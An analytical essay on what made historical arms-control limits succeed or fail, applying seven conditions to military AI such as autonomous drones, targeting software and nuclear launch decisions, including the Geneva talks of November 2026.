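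If the 1972 Convention had included a right to visit suspected sites at short notice, it might have exposed Biopreparat or kept it smaller. But the Soviet Union refused such visits at the time, so insisting on them would probably have meant no treaty. Whether having no treaty would have been worse is disputed. Scharre and Lamberth count the biological ban among the most successful in history despite its violators, and no state has openly used biological weapons in war since 1972. Yet the United States had renounced its weapons before the treaty, and the Soviet Union, which had the largest remaining programme, signed it and then built a bigger one.

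## The conditions that made late limits work

The chemical and biological weapons conventions define their weapons similarly, by purpose, and the United States and the Soviet Union were leading negotiators of both. Members of the chemical convention destroyed their declared stocks while inspectors watched, but the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the biological convention. The difference cannot come from the definitions, so other conditions must have mattered more.

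Seven conditions turn up often enough in the eight cases to be worth testing:

1. **Low net military value.** The weapon is worth little to its owner once the owner counts what rivals could do with the same weapon.
2. **Leverage on both sides.** Each side has, or will soon have, something that the other wants stopped.
3. **A clear line.** Soldiers, factory managers and inspectors can all tell what the rule forbids.
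4. **Violations visible at tolerable exposure.** Each side can catch the cheating that matters without giving away secrets it cannot afford to lose.
5. **The necessary states inside.** The states whose weapons matter take part, or the others have a forum that can proceed without them.
6. **Acceptance by the armed forces and industry.** The people who use or make the weapon agree to the limit, or at least do not fight it.
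7. **A political opening.** A new leader, a scandal or a campaign gives governments a reason to settle now.

The table grades each case as it stood when states were bargaining over the limit. The grades are judgements, and a historian who weighed the evidence differently could move many of them up or down a step. The first five limits changed what states built, kept or used, and the last three achieved much less.

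| Case | Low value | Leverage | Clear line | Visible violations | States inside | Forces and industry | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defences, 1972 | Held | Held | Partly held | Held | Held | Partly held | Held |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Partly held | Held | Held | Held | Held | Absent | Held |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Held | Held | Partly held | Partly held | Held | Partly held | Held |
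| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Held | Absent | Held | Partly held | Held | Partly held | Held |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Partly held | Absent | Held | Partly held | Held | Partly held | Held |
| Submarine warfare, 1930–36 | Absent | Partly held | Partly held | Held | Held | Absent | Held |
| Multiple warheads, 1967–72 | Absent | Absent | Held | Partly held | Held | Absent | Partly held |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Partly held | Absent | Partly held | Absent | Held | Absent | Held |

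### What the weapon is worth

Low military value separates the successes from the failures better than any other condition. It was at least partly present in all five successes and absent for submarines and multiple warheads.

Most people who have studied the question also put a weapon's value first. Scharre and Lamberth built their theory on the work of the law scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts lists six factors that affect how easy a weapon is to regulate: how effective it is, how new, how widely deployed, whether field hospitals can treat its wounds, how far it upsets the military or social order, and how notorious it has become. Crootof, who looks only at bans, lists eight. Four concern the weapon: whether it causes needless suffering, whether it strikes indiscriminately, whether it has proved useful, and whether it is the only means to some end. The other four are whether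 the rule is narrow and clear, whether it builds on an earlier rule, whether the public presses for it, and how many states join and which.

The eight cases support some of these factors better than others. Watts expects widely deployed weapons to resist control, but most states gave up mines, which almost every army had, and Washington declined in 1969 to bargain away multiple warheads that no unit had yet received. The point about hospitals fits blinding lasers, whose wounds no surgeon can repair, but not missile defences. Crootof's question about whether a weapon is the only means to an end fits the cases better. Germany had no good way to fight Britain at sea other than submarines, whereas the American army could use dazzlers in place of blinding lasers.

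Scharre and Lamberth combine the two lists into desirability and feasibility. They consider a limit desirable when a weapon's "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and danger to stability, outweighs its military value. They argue that nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but their owners keep them because no other weapon does the same job. Gas is also useful, because it makes the enemy fight in masks, but most armies have done without it.

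Horror does not distinguish the successes in the table from the failures. Submarine crews left sailors to drown, multiple warheads made a first strike more tempting, and anthrax is at least as frightening as mustard gas. Horror probably explains why campaigners targeted lasers and mines better than it explains why governments accepted limits.

The intermediate-range missiles are the hardest case for the low-value condition because both armies valued them, and Soviet officers were furious at losing the SS-23. But each country could still reach many of the same targets with missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. Accurate conventional weapons, backed by nuclear ones, could also substitute for chemical weapons. A state may therefore give up a useful weapon if it has another way to serve the same purpose.

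Both sides also have to judge the weapon's value similarly. American officials misjudged how much Moscow valued biological weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe suggest that Washington might never have accepted such a weak treaty if it had understood Soviet intentions.

States seem willing to abolish a weapon only if they place little value on it, but willing to cap the numbers of one they value highly. The superpowers limited their long-range nuclear missiles for decades while regarding them as indispensable. A cap only requires a state to stop adding weapons, and an extra missile gains a state little if its rival would match it.

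### How much each side has to see

The submarine rule failed even though sunken ships made violations obvious. The laser and mine bans have almost no verification, yet they have worked much better. How closely states have to watch each other evidently depends on how much a state would gain by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman show why with a model in which one state may arm secretly while another watches. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success is obvious to everyone. If the attempt fails, the watcher notices it with probability *τ*. *S* is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and therefore the most that the watcher could offer as a reward for complying. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be newly armed than caught and punished. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a deal can hold if

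(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the chance of discovery multiplied by the reward the cheat would lose. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, less its cost. Suppose *k* is 1, *λ* is 0.1 and *S* is 20. If *G* is 50, the right side is 4, and the watcher needs to notice only about 11 per cent of failed attempts. If *G* is 150, the right side is 14, and the watcher needs to notice 67 per cent. Satellites or spies may be enough in the first case, but the second will probably need inspectors.

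The transparency-security trade-off adds a second requirement. If inspectors would learn so much that their own state would gain more by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the deal, the inspected state will keep them out. A deal therefore needs a level of inspection high enough to catch cheating but low enough not to endanger the inspected state. Sometimes no such level exists, and the two states go on arming even though both would gain from stopping.

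Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security service that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Anyone who inspected his palaces thoroughly enough to rule out hidden weapons would also have learned how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

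Between the world wars, Britain accepted limits on battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. But it resisted inspections of its wider forces, partly because inspecting them would have shown France how poorly armed Britain was. The head of the navy's ministry worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

The model fits the limits on missile defences, which satellites could check, and the failure to limit multiple warheads, which satellites could not count.

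Intermediate-range missiles are the best test because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over them twice. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, both feared that inspections would expose too much. In the talks of 1985 to 1987, the Americans devised the factory-gate scanner, which revealed little about permitted missiles, and Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. But the first talks had also stalled over missile numbers and over British and French weapons. The Soviet leaders who overrode the generals in the second talks were new, so how dangerous inspections seem depends partly on who is in power.

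The biological convention does not fit the model. Only inspectors could have checked compliance, and neither side would accept them, so the model predicts no treaty. States signed one anyway, and it failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The model also does not cover submarine warfare, because it is about building weapons in peacetime, not how captains use them in war.

Vaynman and Volpe ask which weapons will pose this problem. They examined 24 military technologies, from firearms and railway guns to cyber weapons, and asked how easily an observer can tell the military version of each from the civilian one (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use it (integration). When the two versions are hard to tell apart, inspectors must look harder, and when a technology is widely used, they will see more that has nothing to do with the treaty. Agreement should be easiest over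 a distinctive weapon with few uses, and close to impossible over a widely used technology whose military and civilian versions look the same.

These two measures predict what an agreement will look like better than whether it will last. Vaynman and Volpe grade lasers, mines and submarines as easy to distinguish, so states should be able to rely on their own observation, and all three agreements did leave out routine inspections. But the submarine rule then collapsed, while the other two did not. The measures also don't account for the difficulty of telling similar missiles apart, which held up two of the missile negotiations. No one was likely to mistake an SS-20 for a civilian rocket, but it looked very similar to the SS-25, which was legal. A missile with three warheads also looked much like the same missile with one.

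Vaynman and Volpe grade chemical and biological weapons the same way. Both are hard to tell from civilian products, and the technology behind them is little used within armies but widely used in industry. They attribute the different outcomes to the companies involved. By the 1990s chemical firms were used to government inspectors and had few secrets left that would help a competitor, while biotechnology firms had many. This explains well why the talks on biological inspections failed in 2001. It works less well for 1972, when commercial genetic engineering did not yet exist and the main obstacle to inspections was the Soviet Union.

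### Conditions that help, and one that the cases do not support

All eight cases had a clear line, at least partly, so one may be necessary, but some of the limits still failed. Soldiers must also be able to follow the rule, which Scharre and Lamberth treat as a separate part of feasibility. In the submarine case, a captain who knew exactly what the law required still could not take a freighter's crew aboard.

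They suggest that states might have done better to ban submarines outright, since soldiers cannot break a rule in battle with weapons they do not have. Four of the five successes did limit what states could own in peacetime, while the laser ban covered only use and transfer. But the Treaty of Versailles had already forbidden Germany to have submarines. Germany kept up its expertise through research and partnerships with foreign navies, so a general ban might well have left Britain still facing German submarines.

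Leverage mattered when two rivals were trading one arsenal for another. The Soviet Union would hardly have scrapped its SS-20s without the Pershing IIs, and Nixon valued Safeguard mostly as a bargaining chip. Leverage played little part in the laser and mine bans. Sweden and Canada had nothing to trade that would have changed the American army's position, so they relied on persuasion and the choice of forum.

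In all five successes, presidents, ministers or party leaders overruled some officers or defence officials who wanted to keep the weapon, so a limit does not seem to require the armed forces to accept it. Industry's position seems to matter more. The United States took fifty years to ratify the Geneva Protocol, which American chemical companies lobbied against, but the Senate approved the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which they lobbied for, in four years.

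The membership condition was met in every case, so it cannot explain the three failures. Germany accepted the submarine rules, and the Soviet Union signed the biological convention. The choice of forum did matter for mines, because states that could block a ban in Geneva could not stop one in Ottawa.

### Whether agreements only follow a thaw

All five successes had a political opening, which sceptics of arms control take as evidence that treaties achieve little by themselves. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reviews a century of agreements and finds that arms control has never improved relations between enemies. On this view, hostile governments arm because of their political aims, sign agreements that require them to give up little, and cheat when a treaty becomes inconvenient, while the United States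 keeps its word. The foreword, by Keith Payne, quotes the strategist Colin Gray: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Gray concluded that arms control must fail when relations are hostile and is hardly needed when they are good.

Some of the dates support Gray. Bush and Gorbachev agreed to cut their chemical stocks in June 1990, after the Berlin Wall had come down. The laser and mine bans came in the same calm decade, and countries on Russia's border began leaving the mine ban when the calm ended. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles depended on Gorbachev. Dodge is also right about cheating. The Soviet Union, Russia or Syria secretly broke four of the seven agreements between states, and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 did not persuade the Soviet army to follow.

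The treaty on missile defences is hard to explain as merely a result of good relations. Talks opened in November 1969, 15 months after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Nixon signed the treaty while American forces were still fighting in Vietnam. Relations had improved by then, though it is hard to say how much the talks caused the improvement and how much they resulted from it. The treaty then survived the bitter years of the early 1980s and ended in June 2002, a month after Russia and the United States had signed a new treaty to cut their warheads.

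What states do after leaving a treaty can also show whether it was restraining them. The United States broke ground on a missile defence site banned by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty within days of leaving it. It tested a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty within three weeks of leaving that treaty, although relations with Russia were bad by then and might have led to the same test anyway. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and wants to buy a million now that it has left.

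Dodge points out that the Soviet Union greatly increased its number of warheads after 1972, although American officials had expected limits on defences to slow the offensive arms race. The criticism of the officials is fair, but the increase does not show that the limits on defences failed, because the two governments' agreements did not limit multiple warheads on a missile. The 1972 treaty also allowed research on missile defence while restricting testing and deployment, although Dodge's summary describes it as prohibiting American research.

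Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* explains the timing of agreements differently, arguing that uncertainty about a rival matters more than friendship. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in negotiating. A change of leader, an election defeat or public unrest in the rival country makes it less sure, and a deal becomes worth the risk if it includes close monitoring. Governments that already trust each other respond to upheaval by writing down what they had previously left informal, and they need only light checks.

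The 1987 treaty closely fits Vaynman's account. In December 1986 a Soviet assessment noted that Reagan was in serious trouble at home. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Their doubts helped produce the most intrusive inspections the two countries had yet accepted. The 1972 treaties fit less well, because the Soviet leadership was stable. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and claims only that upheaval makes them more likely on average, so a few exceptions do not refute the theory.

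The dates suggest that a thaw in relations makes agreement easier but isn't necessary, and negotiators who wait for one may miss their chance. The last good chance to ban tests of multiple warheads, for example, came before August 1968, while relations were still hostile.

### Signing a limit and keeping it

States often sign agreements for reasons that later disappear. Political conditions change, and a state that has given up its weapons can no longer bargain with them. By 2014 the United States had no ground-launched intermediate-range missiles left to trade for Russia's new one. The submarine rule of 1936 was easy to sign because states gave up nothing by following it in peacetime. Germany broke it less than three years later, in the first weeks of the Second World War, when it had a strong reason to do so.

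Fear of retaliation in kind explains the restraint over gas in the Second World War, and it fits the two missile treaties while each side could still rebuild. But under the mine ban, Finland promised never to use mines whatever Russia did, so Russia's use of them in Ukraine did not release Finland. Its only lawful response was to withdraw.

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the two missile treaties collapsed because the world no longer had only two great powers. American officials justified leaving the 1972 treaty by pointing to states such as North Korea, and Russia complained that the 1987 treaty did not bind China. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that the treaties with many members had held. Five countries have since left the mine ban, and one of them, Lithuania, has also left the treaty on cluster munitions, so a large membership did not prevent withdrawals. Governments left both kinds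 of treaty mostly because they feared a state that was outside the rule or was breaking it.

Membership did much to determine how long the eight limits lasted, though it did not determine which of them states could agree on. Only four states are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, and no member has ever left, even though Syria was proven to have used chemical weapons.

A treaty can also outlast its means of settling disputes. Inspections of intermediate-range missiles ended years before the dispute over Russia's new missile. Continued inspections might not have saved the treaty, since Russia could have refused them. But the Soviet Union let Americans visit the Krasnoyarsk radar and later tore it down, so a visit can sometimes help when a government wants a way to back down.

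### What eight cases cannot prove

The seven conditions come from the same eight histories used to test them, so a good fit is not surprising. Seven conditions with three possible grades each give 2,187 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. Someone who started with other conditions could probably find a set that fits as well. Whoever assigns the grades also knows how each case ended, and may be tempted to decide that a weapon had little value because its owners gave it up.

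The choice of cases creates other distortions. The best evidence that a treaty changed anything was often that a government had overruled its own officers. Successes picked this way will nearly always show military opposition, which makes the armed forces' acceptance look less important than it may be. The cases also leave out attempts that never reached a conference and restraint without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union both cancelled their anti-satellite weapons programmes in the 1980s, and neither built large numbers of neutron bombs, which kill people while doing less damage to buildings, though no agreement required either decision.

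Five of the eight cases depended mainly on Washington and Moscow. They had negotiated for decades and had satellites over each other's territory, so these cases are a poor guide to a bargain among many states, or to one with China, which has much less experience limiting its own arsenal.

Even a few cases can count against a claim that a condition is always necessary, because one clear exception is enough. The laser ban shows that states can agree without trading arsenals, and the 1987 treaty shows that leaders can override their generals. Eight cases are consistent with the claim that a weapon's owners must be able to do without it, but a ninth could still refute it.

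## Whether the conditions hold for military AI

Armies use AI for many jobs, and a limit that would work for one could be useless for another. Autonomous weapon systems attack without waiting for a person's approval, whereas targeting software proposes people or buildings to attack and leaves the decision to a commander. In nuclear command, AI could sort data from warning satellites and radars or, at the extreme, decide whether to launch. States could limit any one of these uses without limiting the others.

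### What armies have fielded

Simple autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. Since about 1980 American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, because sailors would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy, which dates from around 1990, is a small drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and dives into it. Neither caused much protest, probably because both attack machines. An anti-personnel mine nearly fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, since nobody decides whom it will kill when it explodes.

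Campaigners worry more about drones that can pick out people and vehicles on a battlefield. In Ukraine both armies jam radio signals, so pilots often lose control of their drones in the last few hundred metres. Both armies have fitted some drones with small computers that lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and steer the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that this guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Taking the midpoint of each range, that would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from almost seven to fewer than one and a half.

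A person still picks the targets of the drones that are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes these drones as semi-autonomous, with humans in control "albeit very remotely". Activists say that armies have used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts but have not deployed them widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In the best-known early case, experts working for the United Nations Security Council reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 and could attack without a link to an operator. The experts did not show that the drones had attacked anyone that way.

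Drones do great harm even without full autonomy. In Sudan they caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths this year, according to United Nations figures cited by NPR. A ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of those drones legal.

Targeting software is much more widespread. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In February 2024 an American official said such software had helped choose targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

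No government has said that it lets software decide on a nuclear launch. The Soviet Union came closest to giving software that decision in the mid-1980s, with a system called Perimeter. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and communication with Moscow failed, a few officers in a deep bunker would receive the authority to launch. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still worked. American generals say they want AI to sort warning data faster but want the president to keep deciding whether to launch.

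People who argue for keeping humans in this chain usually cite an incident in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket flames.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

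Parties to the CCW, the 1980 convention that produced the laser ban, have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026, and the convention's review conference that November was the obvious place to start them.

Support looked strong beforehand. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold (2026), *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had drafted a mandate for 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, ending in a draft protocol in 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil,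 Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027.

The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia held it up on the first day by objecting to the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the rest of the week. By Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal. On Friday the chair suggested a "framework protocol", a term that few people in the room understood. That night the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they offered to negotiate an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions but might not be a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and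 restrictions". By half past three the delegates had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

A group of government experts will draft the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, told the Associated Press that the delegates were "pushing the can down the road". The critics have the stronger case on the legal question, because the experts also work by consensus and any of the 128 parties can block a binding text again in 2028. But the convention will at least have a draft, which it has lacked for 12 years.

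The United States says states should follow voluntary guidelines, and in Geneva it proposed spending five years discussing them. Its armed forces already have an internal rule, a Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough.

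China's position is less clear. It was not among the five states that voted no in October, and it has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on fully autonomous weapons. But in a 2022 working paper it described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features, including that no human can intervene at any point and that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Almost any drone that can be switched off would fall outside that description, so China can support a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build.

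Counts of the treaty's supporters vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the conference, but Jurist describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, puts the number at more than 100. The 163 votes in New York were for negotiations on "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Probably about 100 states are willing to discuss a treaty, and fewer would sign a strict one.

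### The Shenzhen understanding

On 19 November, while the delegates in Geneva were still arguing, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

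Bessent first said the agreement was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Under the first version, a person would have to take part in every drone strike. Under the second, an army could release a swarm of autonomous drones as long as a person had ordered the operation. Bessent did not quote any agreed text, but he repeated the second version later in the interview, so it is probably closer to what the leaders discussed.

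The Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions a joint action plan for "strategic stability". In the agency's Russian-language report, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent risks from AI and make sure that it always stays under human control. His remarks could apply to civilian as well as military AI, so the evidence for a military commitment is Bessent's statement.

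The understanding has a precedent from November 2024, when the White House announced that Joe Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version also covers conventional operations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the understanding in writing. Without a written text, neither government can easily accuse the other of breaking it.

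### Two identical drones

Suppose an army has two drones with the same motors, camera, processor and explosive charge. Both find targets, but drone A sends a picture to its operator and attacks only if he presses a button, while drone B attacks without approval. The difference may be a few lines of code that make drone A wait for the button.

An inspector could not tell drone A from drone B by counting, weighing or X-raying them. At Votkinsk, inspectors could identify a banned missile by the length of a rocket stage, but the two drones have no such physical difference.

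The inspector could ask to read the software, but the owner would have good reason to refuse. The code also shows how the drone recognises a tank and copes with jamming, and an enemy who knew that could disguise its tanks. Even a thorough reading would be out of date once the owner loaded a new version, which might take a few minutes.

A drone that recognises targets but has no radio receiver cannot be waiting for anyone's approval to attack, but one with a receiver may or may not wait for it. By checking for receivers, an inspector could therefore prove some violations but could never prove that an army was complying.

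Combat evidence has a similar gap. If a drone chases a swerving truck through an area where jamming has cut every radio link, it must be steering itself. But its pilot may have chosen the truck before losing the signal, as pilots in Ukraine now do.

Changing a drone's software, unlike secretly building missiles, costs almost nothing, almost always works and can stay hidden until a battle. When Coe and Vaynman's model is adjusted for this, a deal holds only if the chance of detection (*τ*) times the cheater's loss if caught (*S*) is at least the gain from cheating (*G*). If *S* is 20 and *G* is 15, the other side has to catch at least three cheats out of four. If *G* is greater than *S*, no inspection is good enough.

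Researchers have suggested since at least 2013 that weapons should keep records for investigators to check after a disputed attack. A drone, for example, would store its video and the operator's approval in a file, and the army would send a digital fingerprint of the file to an international body. The fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the file, does not reveal the contents but no longer matches if anyone alters the file. If another state complained about an attack, the army would hand over only the file for that attack, and the body would compare it with the fingerprint.

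Sealed records would protect most secrets and help an honest army clear its name. They would not show whether the operator had looked at the picture before pressing the button. A dishonest army could also program drone B to write its own approvals. Sealed records would therefore be useful mainly between states that broadly want to comply.

### The seven conditions

The grades below are judgements of conditions as of December 2026, on the same scale used for the eight historical cases. The last column covers only the decision to launch, because states are much less willing to limit AI that sorts warning data.

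| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Targeting software | Nuclear launch decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low net military value | Absent | Absent | Held |
| Leverage on both sides | Partly held | Absent | Partly held |
| A clear line | Partly held | Absent | Held |
| Violations visible at tolerable exposure | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Necessary states inside | Partly held | Absent | Partly held |
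| Acceptance by forces and industry | Absent | Absent | Held |
| A political opening | Partly held | Absent | Held |

The main obstacle to controlling autonomous weapons is that they are becoming more useful. A drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio is very useful in Ukraine, and other armies are watching. The best argument that these weapons have less net value to an army is that they spread easily. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some of them. A rich army might therefore lose more from the spread of cheap autonomous drones than it gained from its own. The American Marines had a similar worry about blinding lasers. But a treaty among governments would do little to stop criminals from building drones, so a general could accept Hehir's point and still want the weapon.

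Washington, Moscow and Beijing each have programmes that the others fear, which gives them some leverage, but none has offered to trade. All three belong to the CCW, and each can block its decisions. Industry has no common position. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Other companies were willing to sell. Guterres, Pope Leo XIV and most governments want a treaty, which creates some political opening. But the war in Ukraine makes a treaty harder to reach, just as it pushed five of Russia's neighbours to leave the mine ban.

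None of the seven conditions holds for targeting software, even partly. Armies value the software because it lets them strike many more targets a day, and a rule that a human must approve each one barely slows them down. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can approve 180 an hour, compared with two if each review took half an hour. A useful limit would therefore have to set a minimum review time or specify what the officer must check. No outsider could verify either without sitting in a command post and reading the target lists, which are among an army's most closely guarded secrets.

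The mandate of the UN expert group in Geneva covers lethal autonomous weapons, so it excludes software that leaves the decision to attack to a person. The United States launched a voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but it does not ban anything. Armies still have to follow the existing laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and require commanders to take precautions to protect them. For now, courts and journalists who investigate particular strikes are likely to limit how armies use this software more than any arms agreement does.

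Almost every condition is more favorable for nuclear launch decisions. A leader gains little by handing the decision to a machine unless he fears that a first strike will kill him before he can respond, and the Soviet Perimeter system addressed that fear while keeping officers in the launch chain. Generals don't want to give up the decision either.

Verification is as hopeless as it is for the drones, since no state will open its nuclear command system to a rival. But it matters much less here, because a state has so little to gain from cheating. In Coe and Vaynman's original formula, suppose that a secret programme costs 1 and has a one in ten chance of success. Cheating is worthwhile only if success is worth more than 10. If success is worth 5, the expected gain is half the cost, and the agreement holds without inspectors.

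The United States, Britain and France had pledged by 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and China joined the United States in a similar statement in 2024. Russia had made no comparable pledge by then. A single text signed by all five is probably the easiest agreement on military AI to reach.

A ban on machines that launch missiles by themselves would be the least demanding agreement, because no state is known to want one. The more likely danger is that software gives a leader bad advice. If software reports with 99 per cent confidence that missiles will land in ten minutes, a president will still make the decision, but he may have no time to question the warning. A more useful agreement would cover the warning stage. The United States, for example, tries to confirm an attack with both satellites and ground radars, and rivals could promise each other never to rely on a single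 source, however high the software's reported confidence. Nobody could verify either agreement, but each side would have its own reasons to keep this promise.

### Banning a class or requiring human control

Governments could regulate autonomous weapons mainly by banning a class, such as weapons that target people, or by requiring a minimum of human control over all of them. Since 2021, the ICRC has asked for a combination of bans on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably and limits on the rest. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who dies crosses a moral red line, and that better technology cannot change this.

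The mine ban is a good model for banning a class of weapons, because an officer can usually tell a mine meant for people from one meant for vehicles. A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would make the same distinction and would not cover the Phalanx or the Harpy. It could also forbid states from owning the weapons in peacetime, as four of the five successful limits did.

Whether a drone targets people or trucks also depends on software, so the two-drone problem remains. But an army that wants to use such a weapon at scale has to test it on human-shaped targets, train units, write manuals and sign contracts. Hundreds of people would know, and one of them might talk, as a defector did about the Soviet biological programme. A commander who switches off the approval button during a battle leaves far less evidence.

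Armies would give up something useful under such a ban, because drones in Ukraine now hunt individual soldiers and cause most of the casualties on both sides. Some drones there are controlled through a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long. The signal can't be jammed, so the pilot keeps control until the drone strikes, which makes these drones a partial substitute for autonomous ones. But the cable can snag, and each drone needs its own pilot, so an army short of people would still prefer autonomous drones. Dazzlers were a better substitute for blinding lasers when those were banned, and armies wanted blinding lasers less than they want autonomous drones.

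A rule on human control has the advantage of covering every weapon, including those not yet invented. Many governments already say they support the idea, but they mean different things by it. One might require a person to approve each strike, while another might be satisfied if a commander chose an area of ten square kilometres and released 50 drones over it for an hour to attack anything that looked like a tank. Both could sign a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" and believe they were complying.

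The strict version would also fail once jamming cut a drone's link. The drone could not get approval, so obeying the rule would mean giving up the attack, much as obeying the old submarine rules meant surfacing in front of an armed merchant ship. A commander under pressure would be tempted to turn the requirement off, and the other side would be unable to tell.

Negotiators could reduce the vagueness by limiting measurable things, such as how long a weapon may search and over what area. Inspectors could check some of these limits by testing the hardware, without reading any code. For example, they could test a drone's battery. If it lasts 20 minutes and the drone flies at 60 kilometres an hour, the drone can travel at most 20 kilometres. Soldiers can fit bigger batteries, but the army has to buy and store them first.

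States will sign a general rule on human control more readily than a ban on a class of weapons, but they will find the ban easier to keep, which fits the record of past limits. If the experts in Geneva can agree on only one, a narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people would probably be more effective, although the United States and Russia are less likely to accept it than a general rule.

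### A treaty outside the CCW

Some campaigners now want to move negotiations out of Geneva. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to act elsewhere. A willing government could invite others to negotiate, as Canada did for mines, or supporters could ask the UN General Assembly, where they have enough votes, to start talks.

The main argument for leaving the CCW is its record. Its last protocol, on unexploded munitions, dates from 2003. In October Belgium warned that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the convention, but the delegates still did not adopt one. The states that want a treaty could write a strict text within a year or two if they did not need Russia's consent. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". By 2028 more armies will own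 autonomous weapons, more companies will depend on selling them, and a ban will have more opponents.

A treaty that only some states join could also affect the rest. Companies in member countries would stop making parts, banks might refuse to lend to manufacturers, and those states might hesitate to sell or display the weapons. The American firm Textron stopped making cluster munitions even though the United States had never joined the treaty banning them.

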